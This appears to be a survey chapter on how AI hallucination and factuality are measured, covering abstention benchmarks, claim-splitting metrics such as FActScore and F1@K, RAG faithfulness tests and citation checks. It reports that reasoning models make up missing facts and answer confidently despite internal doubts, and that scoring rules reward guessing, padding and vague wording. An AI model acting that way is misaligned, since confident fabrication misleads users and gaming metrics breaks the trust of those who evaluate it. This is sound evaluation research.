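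Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to close to zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models in the Llama family abstained hardly any better than small ones. Abstention was 24% lower on average in models trained to reason step by step than in versions without this training. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and gave a firm answer, even when their written reasoning included doubts. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) raised abstention but did not solve the problem.

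Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one open model through the stages of its training. The model abstained less after the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict this, and the result is more direct evidence for it than a comparison of leaderboards, although it comes from a single family of models. A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), finds that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. If that is right, models abstain too rarely at least partly because of what training rewards them for saying.

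The model grader in *AbstentionBench* agreed with human labels on 88% of a checked sample, so small differences between models may not be real. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models on AA-Omniscience show that some newer systems decline far more readily. But those systems were declining questions about obscure facts, and a model that does this well may still fail to notice when a user leaves out necessary information, such as a dog's weight.

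### From one fact to many

Short questions test facts one at a time, while people often ask for explanations, summaries and essays. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on SimpleQA also gets its facts right in a long reply. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this by asking 16 models for the same facts separately and as parts of a longer request. The answers often differed. For example, a model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone but wrongly in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where in the reply a fact came, and both right and wrong answers tended to occur in runs. A good score on short questions is therefore weak evidence about long answers, which need a method that checks each statement within the reply.

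## Long answers: splitting the text into claims and checking each one

A biography or an explanation usually mixes true and false statements, so a single score for the whole answer gives little information. Scoring each sentence is often still too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% mixed supported and unsupported information. Evaluators therefore split a long answer into atomic claims, check each one and combine the results.

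### From an answer to a score

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes. She shared the second with her husband. Her life is an inspiration to us all." A typical evaluation has six steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims, here four.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. "She shared the second with her husband" becomes "Marie Curie shared her second Nobel Prize with Pierre Curie".
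3. It discards what nobody can check, such as the remark about inspiration.
4. A program looks up evidence for each remaining claim in an encyclopedia or a search engine.
5. A model grader labels each claim. The evidence supports the birthplace and the two prizes, but not the shared second prize, because Pierre Curie died five years before it.
6. The program combines the labels. Two of the three claims have support, so the answer scores 67%.

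With a supplied document as the reference, the same steps measure faithfulness, which the next section covers.

### FActScore and the share of supported claims

FActScore is the origin of most later versions of this method. Let $A_y$ be the list of atomic claims in an answer $y$, and let $C$ be the reference, which Min and colleagues call the knowledge source. The score of one answer is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a],$$

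and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it did not decline. This is a measure of precision, the share of what the model stated that has support.

The formula assumes that support is never in dispute, that all claims matter equally and that the reference doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold fairly well for them. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Freelancers corrected machine-made lists of claims, and other freelancers checked the claims against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based Perplexity 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. All three systems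 were less accurate near the end of a biography than near the beginning.

These scores depend on how the formula treats irrelevant claims. The freelancers labelled some claims irrelevant and did not check them, but the published figures show that these claims were still counted in the denominator. This lowered Perplexity's score more than ChatGPT's, because Perplexity often copied irrelevant search results. Without the irrelevant claims, Perplexity would have scored about 85% and ChatGPT about 65%, and the gap would have grown from 13 points to 21.

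Min and colleagues also automated the checking, using a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages and a model that judges each claim against them. For each of the three systems, the best automated version came within two percentage points of the human score, though no one version was best for all three. The version that judged individual claims most accurately did not always come closest to the human score, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. Another version made more mistakes, but it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims in similar numbers, so the errors largely cancelled out. An automated FActScore can therefore be accurate for a model overall without reliably identifying which of its claims are wrong.

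The automated version gave two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, scores of around 40%, but Vicuna made about 46 claims per biography and Alpaca only 17. Precision reflects neither this difference nor refusals, so Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

### F1@K and the reward for length

SAFE, a 2024 method, includes the number of claims in its score. Its developers released it with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that ask for long factual answers. SAFE splits answers into claims with FActScore's instructions, then rewrites vague references and removes claims it classifies as irrelevant (Song, Kim and Iyyer, *VERISCORE*, 2024). It checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

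Precision needs a partner that measures completeness. The usual choice is recall, the share of all relevant facts that an answer includes, but nobody has a full list of the facts about a topic. SAFE's metric, F1@K, uses a target number of supported claims, $K$, instead. If an answer makes $n$ claims and $S$ of them have support, then

$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

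with a score of zero if $S = 0$. Two invented answers to the same question show the effect, with a target of 32:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and cautious | 8 | 8 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Long | 40 | 32 | 80% | 100% | 89% |

The short answer has perfect precision but scores 49 points lower than the long one, which has eight unsupported claims. With a target of $K = 8$, the short answer would score 100% and beat the long one. The two tie at $K = 10$, and the long answer scores higher at any target above that.

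Song and colleagues set $K$ separately for each type of prompt, at the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers. In their six main sets, $K$ ran from 11 to 32, so the long answer would score higher in every one. Using the median also makes a model's score depend on the other models tested. If their answers get longer, $K$ rises and the model's score can fall even if its own answers stay the same.

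F1@K rewards guessing, as the F-score in SimpleQA does. For an answer that has not reached the target, the formula simplifies to $2S/(n+K)$, so an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The short answer above scores 40%, so it would gain from any extra claim with more than a 20% chance of being supported. Once an answer reaches the target, recall cannot rise, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim.

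Answer length also affects real results. In Song and colleagues' tests, a newer version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5, compared with 56.0 for an older version. They attribute the drop to shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences instead of 16. On LongFact, according to Bang and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, while GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, 95.0. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4 when $K$ was 178, so an F1@K score is hard to interpret without the value of $K$.

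### HALoGEN and its nine domains

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate verifier for each of nine domains, because an encyclopedia can't show whether a Python package exists or whether a summary matches an article. The researchers wrote or collected 10,923 prompts and checked about 150,000 answers from 14 models.

| Domain | Prompts | Unit | How the verifier checks it |
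|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1,085 | Imported package | Official package index |
| Scientific references | 1,780 | Title of a cited work | Semantic Scholar, an index of papers |
| Summaries | 1,278 | Atomic claim | GPT-3.5 compares it with the article |
| Simplified texts | 1,000 | Atomic claim | GPT-3.5 compares it with the original |
| Biographies | 682 | Atomic claim | FActScore |
| Meetings that could not have happened | 1,500 | Whole answer | A model judges whether the answer confirms the meeting |
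| Lists with too few possible items | 1,084 | List item | Program |
| Yes-or-no questions | 1,500 | The yes or no | Known answer |
| Counting questions | 1,014 | Listed item | Fixed list of correct items |

The model should decline the prompts in three of the domains. These prompts ask for references that support a false claim, an account of a meeting between people whose lives did not overlap (such as Nietzsche and James Watt), or more list items than exist.

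Ravichander and colleagues report three numbers. The response ratio is the share of prompts a model doesn't decline. The hallucination score is the average share of unsupported units in the answers it gives. The utility score combines them. On an ordinary prompt, an answer scores 1 minus its share of unsupported units, and a refusal scores 0. On a prompt that calls for a refusal, the model scores 1 only if it declines.

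GPT-4's hallucination score was 3% for summaries, 4% for imported packages, 13% for biographies and 86% for yes-or-no questions. The paper's headline claim that models hallucinate up to 86% of their atomic facts comes from the yes-or-no questions, which are very unlike a long answer. The correct reply is "yes" to every question about prime numbers and "no" to every question about senators or flight routes, so a model's tendency to say yes or no can determine its score. RedPajama 3B, a far weaker model, scored 39% on the same questions. The biographies are a better guide to errors in long answers, but all 14 models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

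Some differences are also too small for the verifiers to detect. On a sample of 100 claims from summaries, the verifier agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Its measured rates were 2% for GPT-3.5 and 3% for GPT-4, a difference much smaller than its 9% error rate.

Ravichander and colleagues then searched large collections of training text for the source of the errors, which they sorted into three types:

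- Type A: the training text contained the correct fact.
- Type B: the training text contained the false statement, or a true one that the model took out of context.
- Type C: the training text contained neither.

The types varied by domain. When Llama models named the wrong college for a US senator, the training text often contained the correct one (Type A). Invented Python packages were often Type B. Llama 3 70B made up 29 distinct package names, 21 of which appeared in the collection, for instance as files in somebody's project or as packages that were later withdrawn. Invented meetings were seldom Type B, because the two names rarely appeared in the same document.

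Of the models examined, only OLMo has public training data. For the Llama and GPT models, Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections instead, so not finding a statement there does not prove that the model never saw it.

### How the splitting changes the score

Splitting a text into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This splits into one claim for each state, but further splitting could produce "California exists".

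Splitting the same answer into more claims can raise its score. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had split a statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If all four are supported and the answer's only other claim is false, the answer scores 80%. It would score 50% if the statement counted as a single claim. The extra claims also bring the answer closer to the target in F1@K.

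VeriScore, Song and colleagues' own method, extracts only verifiable claims. Each describes one event or state, along with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor reads the neighbouring sentences to work out what pronouns refer to, and skips advice, fiction and opinion. Three people compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the trivial claims. (They say that it removes verifiable claims too.)

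Researchers still use VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5 as the underlying model. The amount of processing required is a persistent problem. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) notes that a long answer can contain hundreds of claims and that SAFE needs five processing steps for each. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor to VeriScore.

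A claim can also change meaning when it loses its context. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulation during a podcast on electric vehicles. An extractor shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search then turns up evidence that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare, and the grader marks a correct sentence as false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test an extractor by adding the missing context to its claims and checking whether the verdicts change.

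Claimify extracts claims from text and puts any context it infers in brackets. In its developers' tests, a model grader judged that 99% of the extracted claims followed from the source sentence, though the grader disagreed with human labels on 5 of 80 claims. Claimify drops any sentence that is still ambiguous in context, even if part of it is clear and checkable. A model that writes vaguely could therefore avoid having some of its errors counted.

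It is unclear whether splitting improves fact-checking. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence as mixed because splitting makes claims easier to check but also introduces noise. The survey found no criterion guaranteeing that a set of atomic claims preserves the truth of the original.

### Unsupported claims that may be true

A claim may lack support because it is false or because the reference is incomplete. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the claims by Perplexity that their annotators had marked unsupported. In 13 cases, a Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In seven, the annotators relied on what Wikipedia did not mention, such as a film missing from an actor's page. In three, the annotators had made a mistake. For example, they marked as unsupported the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia confirms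 on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's.

A search engine covers more topics but leaves many claims undecided. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results, the evidence supported 176, contradicted only nine, and was inconclusive for the other 135. The automated system could not settle, for example, the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. None of the search results mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, and Song and colleagues found no evidence for or against the claim after a long search of their own.

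VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". In this sample, 144 claims would be unsupported, 94% of them inconclusive. Liu and colleagues' formula would count the inconclusive ones as unknown. A VeriScore precision of 55% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of a model's claims are false. The metric also penalises answers about causes and influences, because a short search excerpt rarely confirms that one event led to another.

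### True claims that mislead, and facts left out

Even with a perfect reference, checking claims separately can miss an error in how they fit together. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A grader could confirm that he won and that he had the reputation without checking whether the victory strengthened it.

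*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test for this weakness called MontageLie. Its misleading texts contain only true statements, in an order that implies a false chain of cause and effect. The study measured how well evaluators told these texts from honest ones using AUC-ROC, the probability that an evaluator rates a randomly chosen honest text above a randomly chosen misleading one. Guessing gives 50%. Methods that check atomic claims stayed below 65%, as did leading language models that judged the whole text at once. The study's own method, DoveScore, addresses this weakness by checking the order of events as well as the individual claims. But *SoK* points out that readers can also infer something false from a true claim, and checking the order of events won't always reveal this.

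Omissions are even harder to detect, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check. Min and colleagues reproduce a biography of Mary I of England that says her father's annulment led to her exclusion from the succession, but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The biography can still score highly for precision. F1@K would not reliably detect the gap either, because any other supported claim, however trivial, counts just as much towards the target. HALoGEN doesn't measure coverage. Alpaca 7B invented no packages in HALoGEN's coding test and tied for the highest utility score, though Ravichander and colleagues note that it seldom wrote useful programs.

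Some newer methods start from a list of facts that a complete answer should contain, and a few give the important ones more weight. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that a list of separate true-or-false checks can't express order, grouping or open-ended coverage. Its benchmark, GAMUT, uses structured marking criteria instead. Someone must then decide in advance what a good answer includes, which the original claim-splitting methods avoided.

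### What OpenAI published in 2026

AI companies also measure factual errors in long answers and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses three sets of prompts: ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model grader with web access looks for factual errors. OpenAI then calculates the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one error.

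OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI does not state in the card whether the tested models could search the web, so the improvement could come from better memory, better use of search or more caution. OpenAI says it chose the prompts for their difficulty and warns that the rates don't describe ordinary use.

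Even a relative reduction depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. If each of $n$ claims has the same independent probability $p$ of being wrong, the share of responses with an error is $1-(1-p)^n$. For answers with 40 claims, cutting the claim-level rate from 5% to 2%, a 60% reduction, would cut the response-level rate from 87% to 55%, only a 36% reduction. Real errors tend to occur together, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found, so fewer responses would contain an error than this formula predicts. OpenAI doesn't specify in its summary of "factual error rates" which of the two rates fell by 60%.

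OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports only on conversations that users had flagged. It measures the share of responses with any factual error and how often the model repeats the flagged error. Again, it does not state whether search was on. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. Flagged conversations are useful for checking whether old errors have been fixed, but they can exaggerate progress. If some of the flagged errors came from Sol, the test includes questions chosen because Sol had failed them.

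The hallucination rates in Astra's launch announcement changed within hours. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the announcement first listed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then 2% and 9.4%, and then the original figures again. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run. Astra's lead over Sol was similar in both sets of figures, at 8.0 and 7.4 points, but its own rate in the second set was about half that in the first.

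Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't estimate the uncertainty in the result. If 4.2% were a share of 500 responses, the 95% confidence interval from sampling alone would be about 2.4% to 6.0%. With 5,000 responses, it would be about 3.6% to 4.8%.

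## Answers based on a supplied document

Many AI products work from documents. A user may paste in a report and ask for a summary. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question. Evaluators usually judge such answers only on faithfulness to the supplied text. As in the Great Fire example, an answer passes if it accurately copies a mistake from the text and fails if it adds a true fact that the text doesn't support.

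An evaluation may fail an answer for adding a fact that isn't in the supplied document, even if the fact is true. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), for example, counts it as a hallucination if a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards when the supplied data don't mention cards. One practical reason is that models often get such details wrong, partly because their training data are out of date, so operators usually tell them to state only facts that the supplied data support.

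### Two ways to check for support

One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must also accept the second. An entailment model is a language model, often a small one, trained to recognise this relation. It takes a passage and a sentence and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the passage implies the sentence. A simple way to score a whole summary is to compare each of its $m$ sentences $s_j$ with every sentence $d_i$ of the document, keep the highest score for each and take the average:

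$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i E(d_i, s_j).$$

Checking an answer by comparing each of its sentences with single sentences of the document fails when the support is spread over two sentences, because neither implies the answer's sentence alone. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes later models that compare larger chunks of text or are trained on errors that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose.

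The other method is to give the document and the answer to a general-purpose model with written instructions for grading. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven sets of instructions. One set requires the grader to label every sentence and copy out the evidence. If the document says only that apples are red and bananas are yellow, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. When GPT-4o gave a single verdict on the whole response, it accepted 94% of the responses that people had judged inaccurate and rejected 1% of the accurate ones. With the sentence-by-sentence instructions, it accepted 32% of the inaccurate responses and rejected 17% of the accurate ones.

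Tamber and colleagues compared both methods on four sets of human-labelled summaries. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 50%. The best model grader, GPT-4o, averaged 77%. HHEM-2.1-Open, a very small scoring model from the software company Vectara, averaged 66% when it judged whole summaries, and a larger model of the same general type averaged 74%.

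### The faithfulness ratio

The usual score for a single answer is the share of its claims that the document supports:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

Like FActScore, this calculation requires splitting the output into claims, but it checks them against the supplied document instead of Wikipedia. For example, an invented notice reads: "The Mill Road library will close on 3 March for roof repairs. The work will take six weeks. Borrowers can return books to the town hall." A model summarises it as: "The Mill Road library closes on 3 March for roof repairs, which will take six months. Borrowers can return books to the town hall on Market Street."

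| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The library closes on 3 March | Supported |
| It closes for roof repairs | Supported |
| The repairs will take six months | Contradicted |
| Borrowers can return books to the town hall | Supported |
| The town hall is on Market Street | Not mentioned |

The ratio is 3/5, or 60%. Suppose that the town hall really is on Market Street and the date in the notice is a misprint for 5 March. Three of the five claims are then true, so the summary also scores 60% for factuality, but the two scores count different claims.

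The ratio treats a contradiction and a harmless addition alike. It also rewards brevity, since "The library will close" would score 100%. Niu and colleagues instead use hallucination density, the number of hallucinated passages per 100 words. This 27-word summary has a density of 7.4. Other frameworks fail any answer that contains an unsupported claim.

### FACTS Grounding and answers too thin to help

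In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Jacovi and colleagues built at Google, a response is accurate only if the supplied document supports every claim that needs support. People wrote its 1,719 prompts, half of which are private. Each prompt combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens (2,500 on average) with a request for a long answer and an instruction to use only the document. The writers avoided tasks that require expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing.

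Under this rule alone, a model could score well by saying very little. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this, but the user learns nothing. The graders therefore also check whether a response addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. In the original version, a response failed this check only if all three graders agreed, so only the least informative answers failed. The check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 83.6%.

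Google has since made the test part of the FACTS Benchmark Suite, which also tests closed-book recall, search and answering questions about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives results from December 2025, obtained with the original grounding prompts but new instructions and two new graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The figures are percentages of accurate responses.

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book | Search |
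|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

All these models now have successors, but the table shows that staying faithful to a supplied document is a separate skill from answering accurately from memory or search. Gemini 3 Pro had the best memory and search results of the 15 models tested, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was more faithful to supplied documents. OpenAI's o3 scored above average when answering from memory but ranked second to last for faithfulness to documents.

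The graders reject some grounded responses, so a grounding score of 74% does not mean that a quarter of the responses contained unsupported claims. On 320 responses that people had rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the grounded ones and GPT-5 accepted 73%. If those rates held for every model, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%. Gemini also accepted about half of the ungrounded responses and GPT-5 about a third, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than as error rates.

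### RAGTruth and FaithBench

Developers need human labels to check their automatic graders. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses by giving 2,965 prompts to each of six models. Two people independently marked the exact words in each response that the supplied text didn't support, and a third reviewed large disagreements. They sorted the errors into conflicts with the source and baseless additions, and labeled each error evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, the source gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, and the response gives 20 to 32. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts.

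The share of responses with at least one hallucination depended heavily on the task:

| Task | All six models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering everyday questions from three passages | 29.1% | 4.9% |
| Summarising news | 29.8% | 7.8% |
| Describing a business from structured data and reviews | 68.6% | 28.1% |

Some of the errors about businesses come from a labelling rule. If the data left the Wi-Fi field blank and the model wrote that there was no Wi-Fi, the annotators counted this as a hallucination. They tagged both these cases and additions that may be true, so that other researchers can exclude them.

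GPT-4 Turbo, used as a grader, caught 98% of the hallucinated responses, but more than half of the responses it flagged contained no hallucinations. The researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on part of RAGTruth. It caught 81% of the hallucinated responses, and about 77% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. The models are old, but the labels are still useful for testing detectors, as in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

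*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests hard cases. It uses 75 short passages, each summarised by ten models, chosen because automatic detectors disagreed most about the summaries. Annotators labelled each hallucination as unwanted, benign (supported by common knowledge or logic, and so possibly welcome to a reader) or questionable, though they often disagreed about the last two. GPT-4o had unwanted hallucinations in 40% of its summaries and hallucinations of any kind in 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were 48% and 83%, and its rank fell from joint third to seventh when all hallucinations were counted. A company that wants helpful background in its summaries would therefore rank the ten models differently from one that forbids it. Both should expect lower rates on ordinary passages.

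The best detector on FaithBench, RAGAS with GPT-4o as the underlying model, reached a balanced accuracy of only 62%. RAGAS splits a summary into claims, and it scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did when judging whole summaries. But across the four datasets Tamber and colleagues used, GPT-4o did better on average with whole summaries, so the value of splitting is unsettled here too. They got a larger improvement from FaithJudge, which shows the grader other summaries of the same article that people have labelled. This raised the best balanced accuracy on the clear-cut FaithBench cases from 69% to 84%, but the method works only for articles that already have such labelled summaries.

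### What finer error labels add

A faithfulness ratio shows how much of an answer lacks support but not the type of error. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained detection models that assign an error to one of 11 types, mark the words concerned and write a correction. Three of the types concern the supplied text: contradicting it, adding baseless information, and omitting details the task required. The ratio doesn't count omissions. The labels can also help a developer choose a remedy. For example, stricter instructions might reduce baseless additions but would help less with a model that misreads tables.

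The labels also show which errors are hardest for the detector to identify. On their own test set, Xu and colleagues report F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 85 for baseless information and 71 for both contradictions and omissions. Among errors about the outside world, the detector did about as well on invented entities (81) and invented claims about real ones (70), but much worse on misremembered facts (36) and on facts wrongly combined or interpreted (27). Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage to the input raised the lowest score from 27 to 52. A detector needs outside knowledge like this to check factuality, though it can check faithfulness using only the supplied document.

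These results come largely from tests on errors that GPT-4o inserted into correct texts. The main HAD model separated correct from hallucinated texts with 89% accuracy on that test. On FaithBench, where the errors are models' own mistakes, its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing. A version that only labels texts as hallucinated or not reached 58%. HAD also marks only one error per text, so it would miss either the six months or Market Street in the library summary.

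### Separating search errors from writing errors

A RAG system can give a wrong answer because the search program found the wrong passages (a retrieval failure) or because the model misused the right ones (a generation failure). Suppose a driver asks a car maker's assistant for the correct tyre pressure, and the search returns the manual for an older model. If the assistant reports that manual's figure accurately, it scores 100% on faithfulness even though the driver gets the wrong pressure.

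An evaluator can separate retrieval errors from generation errors by running the same questions twice, once with passages known to contain the answer and once with whatever the search finds. If a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in the first run and 70 in the second, generation accounts for ten failures and retrieval for roughly 20 more. The evaluator can then check whether the retrieved passages contain the answer to find which questions the search failed on. The split is approximate because irrelevant passages can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when it has the right passage.

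RAGTruth isolates generation by giving every model the same fixed passages. The FACTS suite comes close to separating retrieval from generation by scoring search and grounding in different tests. All models use the same search engine in the search test, but they choose their own queries and must also interpret the results, so a low score can still reflect a failure in either retrieval or generation. Grading also differs, since the search test compares a short answer with a reference and the grounding test checks every claim in a long one. Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 84% for search and 69% for grounding therefore don't show that it is better at finding documents than at using them.

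### From short news stories to long and conflicting documents

The best-known faithfulness ranking comes from Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Models summarise a set of articles, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that count as hallucinated, leaving out articles it declined to summarise. Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised. The articles are private, so outsiders can't check the scores against them. *FaithBench*, a study led by Vectara's own researchers, found that HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 55%, although the researchers had chosen the summaries partly because an open version of HHEM disagreed with other detectors.

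Vectara's original leaderboard, launched in 2023, used about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words, many of them from news sites and Wikipedia. The leading models' scores eventually bunched together at the top. Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 texts of up to 32,000 tokens, including legal, medical and financial material. About half are complex, such as a page from a chip's reference manual. Vectara describes the new hallucination rates as "much higher than before". Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

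Hallucination rates rose because Vectara changed its test, not because the models became less faithful. Vectara changed the prompt as well as the documents, so the documents may not explain the whole increase. But within the new set, rates were generally higher for longer articles and consistently higher for complex ones. Using a different grader and test set can shift the figures just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 6.65% of responses according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), but 26% of its responses failed FACTS Grounding.

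The effect of a document's length on hallucination depends on the task. In RAGTruth, the average number of hallucinations per news summary rose from 0.29 for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest. Niu and colleagues found no such rise for question answering or business descriptions, possibly because that material is more structured. The kind of material can matter more than its length, since GPT-4's rate was over three times as high for business data as for news. Long texts are also a problem for hallucination detectors, many of which can process only short ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a human-labelled RAG benchmark with very long inputs, and finds that current detectors still have ample room to improve.

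Conflicting documents raise a different problem. Suppose a shop's old policy allows returns within 14 days, its new one allows 30, and the search finds both. One passage fully supports the answer "14 days" and the other contradicts it. An entailment score that keeps the best match would pass the answer, while a model grader might accept or reject it, depending on its instructions. Liu and colleagues' conflict policy, the rule for which source wins, would determine whether the answer should pass, but the designer has to write that rule first. FaithBench doesn't test such cases because Bao and colleagues removed passages that contradicted themselves.

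## Citations: whether the source exists, supports the claim and can be trusted

Many chatbots can now search the web, choose their own sources and attach links to their answers. Checking such an answer takes more than comparing it with a supplied document, because the source may be missing, irrelevant or unreliable. An evaluator can run four separate checks.

| Check | What software can do | What still needs a person |
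|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there such a work, with these authors, title and date? | Open the web address or search a catalogue of publications | Confirm suspected inventions, because catalogues have gaps |
| Support: does the work say what the answer claims? | Fetch the full text and have a model grader compare it with the claim | Settle technical and partly supported claims |
| Coverage: does every claim that needs a source have one? | Split the answer into claims and list those without a citation | Decide which claims need a source |
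| Quality: is the source authoritative and current? | Look up the publisher, the date or the number of citations | Judge whether the source suits the question |

An answer can pass one check and fail another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives examples from "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. One report said that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of the accounting firm's annual fee income. The cited press release is real and confirms the $1 billion, but not the percentage, so the sentence fails on support. Another case fails on coverage because one part of the system had noted a 1992 Berkshire Hathaway shareholder letter as its source, but the part that wrote the report left the citation out.

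### Checking that a source exists

Web addresses are the easiest to check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used a program to request every cited page. If a page didn't load, the program looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. An archived copy meant the page had once existed. If there was none, they counted the address as hallucinated.

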